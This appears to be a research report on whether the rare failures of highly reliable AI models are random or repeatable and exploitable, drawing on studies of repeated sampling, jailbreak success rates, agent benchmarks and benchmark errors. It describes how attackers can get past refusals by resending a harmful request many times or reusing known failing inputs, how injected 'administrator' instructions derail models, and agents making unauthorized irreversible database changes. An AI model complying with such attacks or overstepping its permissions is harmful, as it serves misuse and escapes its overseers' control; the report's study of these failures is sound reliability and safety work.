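# Are the rare remaining failures of highly reliable AI models random or systematically exploitable?

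## What would make a rare failure random, and what would make it systematic?

Residual failures are the errors that an AI model still makes after its average error rate has become very low. Even a model that handles 999 in 1,000 requests correctly will fail many times if it is popular enough, and some of its users want it to fail. For them, the pattern of failures matters more than the average rate. When failures are random, any request might produce one, and an attacker has to keep trying until that happens. But if failures are systematic, so that a few particular inputs cause one every time, an attacker who learns those inputs can make the model fail at will.

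An error rate cannot distinguish random failures from systematic ones, because it averages over both the test inputs and the chance variation in each answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It notes that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

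The randomness comes from how a language model writes. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. One early draw can send the rest of the answer down a different path. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. Even then, the output can vary between runs, for instance because rounding in the arithmetic can change with the number of other requests on the server. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever a model allowed it, and still found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

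### Two models with the same score

Safety engineers distinguished random from systematic failures long before language models. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014), part of an official vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate. The IADC Lexicon's entry *Random Failure* quotes a technical standard that distinguishes the two by probability: a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once certain conditions hold.

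In a language model, a random failure depends on chance in sampling, so the same input usually succeeds when rerun. A systematic failure recurs on the same input, or on a group of inputs that someone can describe. Either kind is exploitable if an attacker can find and trigger it with a practical amount of effort.

Two hypothetical models could both score 99.9%, one with random failures and the other with systematic ones. The first has a 0.1% chance of failing on each input. The second always fails on a particular 0.1% of inputs and never on the rest.

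| What somebody does | Chance that Model A fails | Chance that Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one ordinary input once | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tries 1,000 different ordinary inputs once each | about 63% at least once | about 63% at least once |
| Tries one input 1,000 times | about 63% at least once, whatever the input | 100% on a bad input, from the first try; 0% on any other |
| Reruns an input that has just failed | 0.1% | 100% |
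| Picks an input known to be bad for Model B | 0.1% | 100% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.999^1000. The two models look identical as long as every input is new, as in most benchmarks, which ask each question only once. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, made the same observation about conventional software. A program that fails on some input will fail on it again until a programmer removes the fault. But nobody can predict when the next triggering input will arrive, so the failures look random to users even though the mechanism is deterministic.

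Rerunning a failed input once is nearly enough to tell the two models apart, while rerunning every input is inefficient. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. Model B would score exactly 1 and Model A about 0.996. A single task with both successes and failures would rule out Model B, but with five runs on each of 100 tasks, Model A would have only about a 39% chance of producing one.

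Random failures can still be exploited. An attacker who wants one particular dangerous answer from Model A can send the same request repeatedly. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 693rd try and 95% at about the 3,000th. This works for any request and takes no skill. The obstacles are the price of each try, the difficulty of recognising a success among the failures, and the possibility that the provider notices thousands of identical messages. The same attack would most likely fail against Model B, because if Model B handles a request correctly once, it does so every time.

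A systematic failure can still be hard to find. Suppose Model B's bad inputs are scattered without any pattern. An attacker can then do no better than try inputs blindly, and should expect to need about 1,000 of them to hit the first failure, as with Model A. Unlike with Model A, the attacker can then reuse that input to trigger the failure again without more searching, and can pass it on to other people.

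### Three sources of variation

Real models are neither A nor B. Each input has its own probability of failure, somewhere between 0 and 1, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call its elicitation probability when the failure is some unwanted behaviour. What matters is how these probabilities spread across inputs, and there is a standard way to express that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a model's results into two parts:

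total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to one question

The total variance for both imaginary models is 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.000999. In Model A it all comes from the second term, because every input is equally risky, while in Model B it all comes from the first, because repeated answers to the same input always have the same outcome.

The variance between questions can be divided further, because one question can be worded in many ways. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the stable difficulty of an item from sensitivity to phrasing and from variability between runs. However, its experiments used only one run for each item and wording, so some of the apparent sensitivity to phrasing may be variation between runs, and its figure for phrasing is an upper bound. Similarly, when a model refuses a request but answers a reworded version, the new wording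 may not be the cause, since the original might also have worked on the next try.

Differences between models are the remaining source of variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured the effects of the prompt, the choice of model and repeated sampling. For the quantity of output, the choice of model explained 51% of the variance, repeated sampling 34% and the prompt 4%. For quality, the prompt explained 36% and repeated sampling 11%. The study measured creative output rather than errors, so these percentages do not carry over to rare failures. They do suggest that how random a language model appears depends on what is measured, even within one experiment.

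A failure can also be both random and systematic. A model might fail 30% of the time on a certain type of question. Its failures are then systematic across that type, even though chance determines whether it fails on any particular question.

### Jailbreaks and attack success rates

Much of the evidence about deliberate attacks concerns safety training. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, and often add filters around the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help that its safety training or filters should have prevented. Unlike a user who gets a wrong sum, the person writing a jailbreak wants the model to fail, so evidence about jailbreaks may not apply to ordinary mistakes, or vice versa.

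Researchers usually report jailbreaks as an attack success rate, or ASR. They apply an attack to a set of harmful requests, and a judge (a person, a list of keywords or another model) decides whether each response counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an ASR generally gives the fraction of *goals* that the attacker achieved, not the fraction of attempts that worked. The two are equal with one attempt per request but can differ greatly with more, so the label should include the number of attempts. ASR@N is the share of requests that an attack breaks within N attempts.

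In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old open model. Asked once, it complied with none of them. They then collected 100 answers to each unchanged request at an ordinary temperature, and a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. As few as 25 harmful answers among the 5,000, or 0.5%, could produce that result. The result also depends on the judge. A check that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases put the figure at 100%, since it also passed incoherent text, while an informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. An experiment on one small model cannot show how current systems behave, but it does show that a model that refuses a request once may still comply when asked again.

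Chouldechova and colleagues found something close to the Model A and Model B puzzle in real data. They repeatedly sampled answers from two Llama 2 chat models to 100 harmful requests, under 49 different sampling settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from almost zero to a small chance, which is enough over 49 tries. The failures were therefore spread over more requests, which helped an attacker who could keep trying.

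### Whose inputs the error rate describes

Model B's 0.1% failure rate depends on inputs arriving in the same mix as in the test. With a different mix, the rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, whereas Model A's stays at 0.1% whatever people type. This difference helps with an old disagreement among engineers. *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, quotes a standard according to which engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not that of systematic failures. Littlewood holds that probabilities suit both kinds, though he adds that one should speak of the reliability of a program *in a particular environment*. Both positions seem right about Model B, because it has a valid failure rate for ordinary users, but that rate is almost no guide to how often it would fail for anyone else.

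In Littlewood's figures for large IBM systems, about a third of the software faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. That rarity is reassuring if users can only hit the trigger by chance, but it gives no protection against somebody who already knows the trigger.

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe a flaw at one of Britain's largest banks, which stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the central computers were busy overnight. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN, took the victim's money, and taught the trick to others. Honest customers do not rewrite their cards, so years of ordinary withdrawals could have passed without one such failure.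 The paper's title refers to a system that a hostile opponent makes go wrong at the worst possible moment. "Murphy's computer", by contrast, only has to cope with what Schneier (2001), in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls random errors and mistakes.

AI developers do test their models on hostile inputs. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement on that set, but the figure is again an average over an assembled collection, and an attacker has no reason to draw from it evenly. The attacker would rather start from the 8.5% that got through, or from something the set does not contain. No one can list every hostile input in advance, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that frameworks for anticipating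 misuse are still immature.

### Four tests

Four questions help to place a real failure between the two imaginary models. Does the failure repeat? Do the failing inputs cluster? Can an attacker find the cluster with little effort? Does the attack carry over to new requests or other models?

The easiest check is to rerun the failing input unchanged many times and measure how often the failure recurs. A rate near zero points towards Model A and a rate near 100% towards Model B, though anything in between is possible.

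Clustering is a property of the error set, which is all the inputs on which a model fails. Bishop presented evidence in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* that faults in conventional software can occupy connected regions of the input space, which he called "blob" defects. Inputs near a failing one are then likely to fail too. Text has no such obvious geometry, so researchers look for a property that the failing inputs share, such as a topic, a language or a turn of phrase. Any set of failures will have something in common if one looks long enough, so a description of a cluster is useful when it predicts failures on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

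How easily an attacker can find the cluster depends on their number of attempts, money, skill, and access to the model's internals. It also depends on whether the attack is static, staying the same whatever the target answers, or adaptive, using each answer to choose the next attempt. The natural baseline is sending the same request repeatedly. If a search needs as many tries as that, the attacker has gained nothing from any structure in the failures.

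How far the damage from an attack spreads depends on transfer, which is the attack's success on models other than the one it was built against. Within a single model, a universal jailbreak poses a similar risk because it works on most harmful requests in a domain. Across models, the risk is shared faults. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Failures and Failure Classification* that copies of the same systematic fault make separate systems fail together under similar conditions, which defeats the purpose of a backup. If two models each fail on one request in a thousand, independently and by chance, both fail on the same request once in a million. If they share the same bad inputs, that rises to once in a thousand, and the second model adds no protection.

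## Does a model that gets something wrong get it wrong every time?

Some models mostly repeat their mistakes and others mostly don't, even when their average scores are nearly the same. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested this by running identical inputs many times, using exam questions, harmful requests and office tasks. Most of the models they tested fail far more often than once in a thousand, so the results are better evidence about mistakes in general than about the few that remain in a very reliable model.

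### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Statisticians have long divided a predictor's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. In textbooks the scatter comes from training the model again on different data. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, kept the trained model fixed and repeated the question instead, so that the scatter comes mainly from chance in the sampling. The formula is the usual one:

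error = bias² + variance

A model's "error-incoherence" is its variance divided by its error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake on every repeat, and approaches 1 as the mistakes become inconsistent.

The arithmetic is easiest when an answer simply scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. Here is a made-up set of two questions:

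| | Right answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Question 2 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Both | 50% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The 0.32 means that if we pick one of the model's wrong answers at random and ask that question again, the model has a 32% chance of getting it right. On the same measure, Model A from the previous section, whose failures are purely random, scores 0.999, and Model B, which always fails on the same inputs, scores 0.

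Incoherence has a less precise meaning when a question has several wrong answers. Suppose a model never picks the right option on a four-way question but chooses each of the three wrong ones equally often. Its incoherence is one third (using squared errors on the four options), even though rerunning the question never produces the right answer.

### Longer reasoning, more variable mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, which are "reasoning" models that write out intermediate steps before answering. These models were current in summer 2025 and are now old. The tasks were GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems for an agent to fix) and a set of questions about safety, such as how the model regards being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.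 For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten sets of example questions in the prompt, one set at a time, and collected three answers with each, so some of the measured variance reflects changes in the prompt.

On all of these tasks, the models' mistakes became more variable as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could have explained this, since long reasoning is also a sign of a hard question. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were much more variable in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

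So difficulty alone can't be the explanation. It's less clear that length is the cause, since a model that loses track of a problem might both write more and give inconsistent answers. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, errors became slightly less variable for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results on model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more variable, but Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3's errors on the hardest questions did not become more variable with size. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did.

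They also ran a synthetic test in which they trained tiny transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) to imitate an optimiser, an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The networks had about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, and each took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks had much less bias but only somewhat less variance, so variance made up a growing share of their error. Hägele and colleagues read this as a sign that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

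This experiment is a poor guide to whether models repeat their mistakes, though. The networks always chose the most probable next token, and the variance came from the different starting points. A network that went wrong from one starting point would presumably go wrong again if restarted there. In this report's terms, those failures are systematic, and the measure counts them as incoherent only because it treats the starting point as random.

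Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduces the random part of the error. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options across groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, but bias did not change. Majority voting can even make a wrong answer more likely. If both questions in the table above had only two options, a majority of 11 answers would be right 98.8% of the time on Question 1 and wrong 98.8% of the time on Question 2. Ensembling is also little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

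### The dispute over the ratio

Critics objected that a ratio doesn't show how large its parts are. If a model's variance is one in a thousand and its bias one in a million, almost all of its error is "incoherent", but that doesn't show how much harm the rare errors do. A broken program that prints the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. Critics also argued that the claims about scale went beyond the data. They said that in most comparisons between smaller and larger models, errors became more consistent with size or didn't change, and that toy networks can't support predictions about superhuman systems.

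Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the ratio is meant to separate the type of error from its frequency, and he accepted that the broken program counts as coherent. As evidence about scale, he cited the synthetic test and a survey in which people judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. He added that trends measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones. He conceded that the accompanying blog post had been sloppy. Hägele and colleagues revised it, and they now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

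The critics have the stronger argument about scale. In the survey, 11 people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models, one group by intelligence and the other by coherence. Those rankings are very weak evidence about whether a model repeats its mistakes. The finding on length is much better supported, and Sohl-Dickstein gives it more weight.

A high ratio also doesn't mean that failures are spread evenly over inputs, because the ratio is calculated for one question at a time. A Model C that fails 10% of the time on 1% of its inputs and never on the others would have an error rate of 0.1%, the same as Model A's, and an incoherence of 0.9, against Model A's 0.999. Both models' failures would look almost entirely random. But someone who knows Model C's bad inputs would need about 10 tries to get a failure, compared with about 1,000 for Model A. Telling the two models apart requires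 separate results for each input.

### The same request, refused and then answered

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance draws) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied across the 20 responses for 18% to 28% of requests, with an average of 24.9%. Counting partial help as compliance lowered the average to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowered the average to 11.4%.

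Most requests got the same treatment all 20 times, and the unstable ones, where fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, were concentrated in certain topics. 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. The gap between topics is large, though the figures are rough because he assigned the topics afterwards by keyword.

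Some of the apparent randomness came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled the five inconsistently in nine of those cases. A researcher who compared only the labels, and not the responses, would have attributed all nine inconsistencies to the model.

Temperature made less difference in Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026). In the calibration runs, with 100 samples of each prompt at each temperature, the share of unsafe or otherwise failed responses was about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The failure rate at temperature zero, where sampling is least random, was thus nearly three quarters of the highest rate. It would be surprising if chance draws caused most of the failures, though these rates don't prove that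 the same prompts failed each time.

In models that reason before answering, much of the variation seems to arise during the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared responses to a prompt alone with responses to the same prompt plus a fixed reasoning text, and reported that decisions to refuse or comply were more consistent when the reasoning was fixed. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding on length, since a longer chain of reasoning has more points where random variation can enter.

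### Agents that repeat the same task

Researchers who test agents usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. A wide gap between them means that results depend on chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks more simply, into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves.

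*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative counts. The researchers gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Average success | Tasks never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed | Share of all failed runs that came from never-passed tasks |
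|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, differ by less than one percentage point on average, but they fail in very different ways. Astra is closer to Model B because it fails repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks. Kimi-K3 is closer to Model A, since it solved all but 31 tasks at least once but only 68 reliably. Faulty tasks can't explain Astra's record, because Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved. Some of the variation between runs may come from the simulated customer, which was played by another model, but all the agents were tested with the same setup.

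The pattern also changes with the type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks, which were labelled "go", "divert" or "stop". On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task fully right on all three attempts. On each "stop" task, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts or failed on all three, while GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic.

Safety failures by coding agents were mostly repeatable in *V³AST-Bench* (2026). It tests many combinations of a task and a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), with four runs of each. A single run was compromised in 46.0% of combinations, and at least one of four runs was compromised in 55.0%. If every run had carried the same independent 46% risk, the four-run figure would have been about 91%. The published figures imply that about 37% of combinations were compromised in all four runs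 and 45% in none.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He ran nine models on 20 administrative tasks, 2,128 runs in all, and checked the database for irreversible changes the agent wasn't authorized to make. No model made such changes on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 5 of 32 runs on a task that required approval from a review board, so a single test run would miss the problem 84% of the time.

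However, Khurdi designed the tasks to produce intermediate rates of damage, so they can't show how common such rates are in ordinary work. Even here, all of Opus 4.6's failures were on one task, much as in Model C. Whether a given run of that task went wrong was a matter of chance, but Opus 4.6 did no damage in its 192 runs on the other 19 tasks.

Labels such as "always" and "never" also depend on the number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent with no recorded successes may still have some chance of succeeding. Likewise, an agent with no recorded failures may still fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, an input with 20 clean runs could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, and one with 100 clean runs a rate as high as 3%. As with Model A, it would take about 3,000 runs to reliably detect a one-in-a-thousand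 failure. The largest sample reported in these studies is the 320 answers per question that Hägele and colleagues collected for their ensembling test.

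## What do the last mistakes of highly accurate models have in common?

Many of the last recorded mistakes of a very accurate model are mistakes in the test. Benchmarks contain wrong reference answers, questions with missing information and questions with more than one sensible reading, and even a perfect model loses marks on these. If 1% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and a model truly errs on only 0.1% of questions, a test of 10,000 questions will record about 110 errors, about 100 of them caused by the wrong reference answers. Any pattern in those 110 errors would mostly reflect flaws in the benchmark.

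### How many errors survive cleaning

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks that many researchers regarded as solved. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and threw out questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One question about cows, for example, began with ten stalls and ended with twenty. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks. Four of them show how much the results varied:

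| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to faulty questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Faulty items caused at least three quarters of the recorded errors in 8 of the 14 benchmarks with figures on this. All 24 models still made genuine errors on the 274 questions in the cleaned version of GSM8K, from one for the best model to 19 for the weakest. Most of the models also failed a question about someone who found that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". They took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the counts are weak evidence about current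 ones.

A few of the surviving errors still look debatable. In one GSM8K question, a company gives a yearly rise to anyone who has stayed five years, and the task is to work out what an employee who has just reached five years will earn after three more. Six models answered $10,080, which is marked wrong but is correct if she gets one rise for reaching five years and three more after that. When several models give the same "wrong" answer, the question is worth rechecking, although models can also share real mistakes.

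The cleaned sets are also too small to measure very low error rates. A model with a perfect score on 274 questions could still have an error rate as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI's page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a set of research-level mathematics problems, reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports many wrong or inconsistent answers in every public benchmark its researchers reviewed for these tasks.

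Checking every benchmark answer by hand is expensive, so Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the results of 114 models to find suspicious items in the answer keys of seven benchmarks. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Of the 200 items that the method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were faulty. Land also found that new benchmarks often copy items from old ones, including their errors. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models, and may have been trained on the benchmark. A nearly perfect score on a faulty benchmark can therefore be a sign that a model has learned the benchmark's errors.

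### The same kinds of error on different images

Image recognition reached this stage earlier. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that models have to sort into 1,000 classes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one model made on 20,000 of the images. They struck out 298 because the model's answer was right or arguable, or because the label was faulty. About 41% of the remaining 378 were "major" errors, which would be obvious to a person who knows the classes.

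About 78% of the 378 mistakes were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. This hardly helps to predict which images a model will get wrong, because most of the confused pairs of classes came up only once or twice, and the most common ones, such as American chameleon and green lizard, came up five times each. A second, more accurate model got 209 of the images the first model had missed right and made new mistakes on others, but its mix of error types was statistically indistinguishable from the first model's.

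### From one odd mistake to a pattern

Vendrow and colleagues found two patterns that predict failures. They noticed the first in a history question that asked which of two events happened second. Nine models named the earlier event, in most cases after working out the order correctly. The researchers then generated 50 similar questions and asked each one twice, swapping the order in which the events were listed. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small failed more than 85% of the time, whereas guessing would fail about half the time. Many other models failed at least 25% of the time, compared with a median error rate of under 3% on the benchmark that the original question came from.

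The second pattern is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. Asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 pupils, it correctly got 737, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that you can't hire a fraction of a bus. It had made the same mistake on a question whose answer was 5. Both answers have few divisors, so the researchers wrote new division problems to see if that mattered. The model wrongly rounded up 20% of the time when the answer was prime, and less often when the answer had more divisors.

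Both descriptions meet the standard for a real cluster, because they predicted failures on questions not yet asked. For the three worst models, the "which happened second" questions are close to Model B's bad inputs, which fail every time. The rounding error is harder to classify, because the published averages don't show whether each question with a prime answer fails a fifth of the time or a fifth of those questions fail every time.

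### Searching for groups without finding false ones

Spotting patterns by reading wrong answers takes luck, so researchers have built tools for "slice discovery", where a slice is a group of inputs that share some property. SliceFinder and SliceLine search through combinations of recorded properties, such as a question's length and topic. Domino and Spotlight look for regions with many errors in learned representations, where similar inputs lie close together. LADDER and HiBug2 use language or generated attributes to propose explanations.

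A search through enough groups will always find some that look bad by chance. An analyst who tests 41 independent properties unrelated to the errors, at the usual 5% significance level, has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. Taking the properties three at a time gives another 10,660 groups to test. The largest difference is also likely to be exaggerated, because chance helped make it the largest.

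Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS to filter out false patterns:

1. The auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties before looking at the errors, and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, JANUS calculates the "lift" on the discovery set, which is the error rate of questions with the property minus the error rate of those without it.
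3. It creates decoys by taking a property and shuffling its yes/no labels among the questions. A decoy group is as large as the real one but has no connection with the errors, so any lift it shows is due to chance.
4. It uses the decoys to decide how large a lift must be, in either direction, to count.
5. It recalculates the lift of each surviving property on the holdout set. It reports the property only if the same group still does worse, the gap is at least 10 percentage points and both groups are large enough.

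The fourth step relies on an estimate of how many findings are false:

estimated false share = (real properties ÷ decoys) × decoys that pass ÷ real properties that pass

JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which an estimated 10% or less of the real properties that pass would do so by chance. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties pass, along with 8 of 200 decoys. By chance alone, about 10 × 8/200 = 0.4 real properties would pass, which is 7% of the six.

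Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5, first with 160 questions about finding a code in linked tables. They had made some questions harder by requiring a longer chain of lookups. The model failed 65% of the harder questions and 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed this pattern, four others that overlap with it, and one property that was associated with fewer errors.

It confirmed no candidates on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, though SliceLine picked out a group of LongBench questions with a 93% error rate. One rejected LongBench candidate shows why the holdout set matters. Questions dense in names had an error rate 36 points lower than the others on the discovery set, but only 5 points lower on the holdout set. The discovery-set difference would have looked significant on its own (p = 0.008), but it was one of 34 tested.

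JANUS also misses most real patterns of moderate size. In simulations where one property truly raised the error rate, JANUS confirmed a 5-point increase in at most 1% of runs and a 15-point increase in 4% to 10%, depending on the set-up. The increase had to reach about 36 to 47 points before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of runs. The samples were small, with 115 to 160 questions each, and larger ones would help.

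The procedure also has no proven advantage over older methods, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard way to adjust for many tests, found the same six patterns in the lookup questions. When the researchers shuffled the errors in the LongBench sample so that no pattern could be real, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs, while the standard correction did so in 1.4%. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate to about 4%.

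These results all come from questions that Haiku got wrong 36% to 51% of the time, and rare failures would be much harder to analyse. Model C from the previous section fails 10% of the time on 1% of its inputs. A test of 1,000 questions would include about ten of those inputs and produce about one failure, too few to show a pattern. Collecting 100 failures would take about 100,000 questions, and if 1% of the answer key is wrong, the test would also record about 1,000 false errors. So the lack of a visible pattern in an audit of a very accurate model is weak evidence that its failures are random.

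### Kinds of mistake and kinds of input

Another approach is to sort the mistakes by type. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. A language model compared each wrong answer with the reference answer and other models' correct answers, where these existed, and labeled the first major error. It then grouped these labels into 17 categories, which make up ErrorAtlas.

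The largest category, at 15.6% of failures, was leaving out something the question required. It occurred in 82 of the 83 models and 31 of the 35 datasets. In one case, a model had to solve an equation in whole numbers, found all three solutions, and put only one in its final answer. Misreading the task came second at 11.5%, ahead of faulty logic at 9.1%. The order depends heavily on the questions. On three benchmarks of difficult reasoning and mathematics, faulty logic and miscalculation made up 57% of errors and omissions only 8%.

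ErrorAtlas's categories depend partly on how the labelling instructions are worded. A second language model accepted 91% of the diagnoses, but when the researchers reworded the instructions and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand, a quarter named a different error. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) treats such categories as a noisy proxy for the underlying ways in which models fail. Whether anyone could list all of those is a separate question. ErrorAtlas also covers many models that fail often, so its proportions may not hold for the last few errors of a very reliable one. And a category such as "omission" describes what went wrong but doesn't identify which questions will cause the same error again.

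*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) gets closer to that by deliberately altering the inputs. The study changed 100 school maths problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Six of the changes don't affect the right answer: rewording, typing errors, new layout, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should object instead of giving a number. Four models from 2024 and 2025 attempted all 4,473 altered problems that passed automatic checks.

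The strongest model, o4-mini, solved 98% of the original problems and scored between 96% and 99% on each of the first five kinds of change, with heavily altered problems given more weight. But all four models shared two weaknesses. One was conflicting instructions, such as added text that claims an administrator's authority and tells the model to do something else. At some level of severity, these instructions pushed every model's accuracy below 80% of its score on the original problems, though o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell that far only at the highest level.

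The other shared weakness was problems with impossible premises. Three of the models, including o4-mini, objected to only 7% to 8% of these problems and usually did the arithmetic and returned a number for the rest. Phi4-mini, a small open model and the weakest on ordinary problems, objected to 47%. The instruction to give a final number may have discouraged objections, but it can't be the whole explanation, because under the same instructions all four models objected to at least 92% of problems with essential information missing. The study covered only one type of task, and another language model judged whether the responses counted as objections. Still, these are kinds of inputs that someone can describe and produce at will.

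### What a cluster is worth to an attacker

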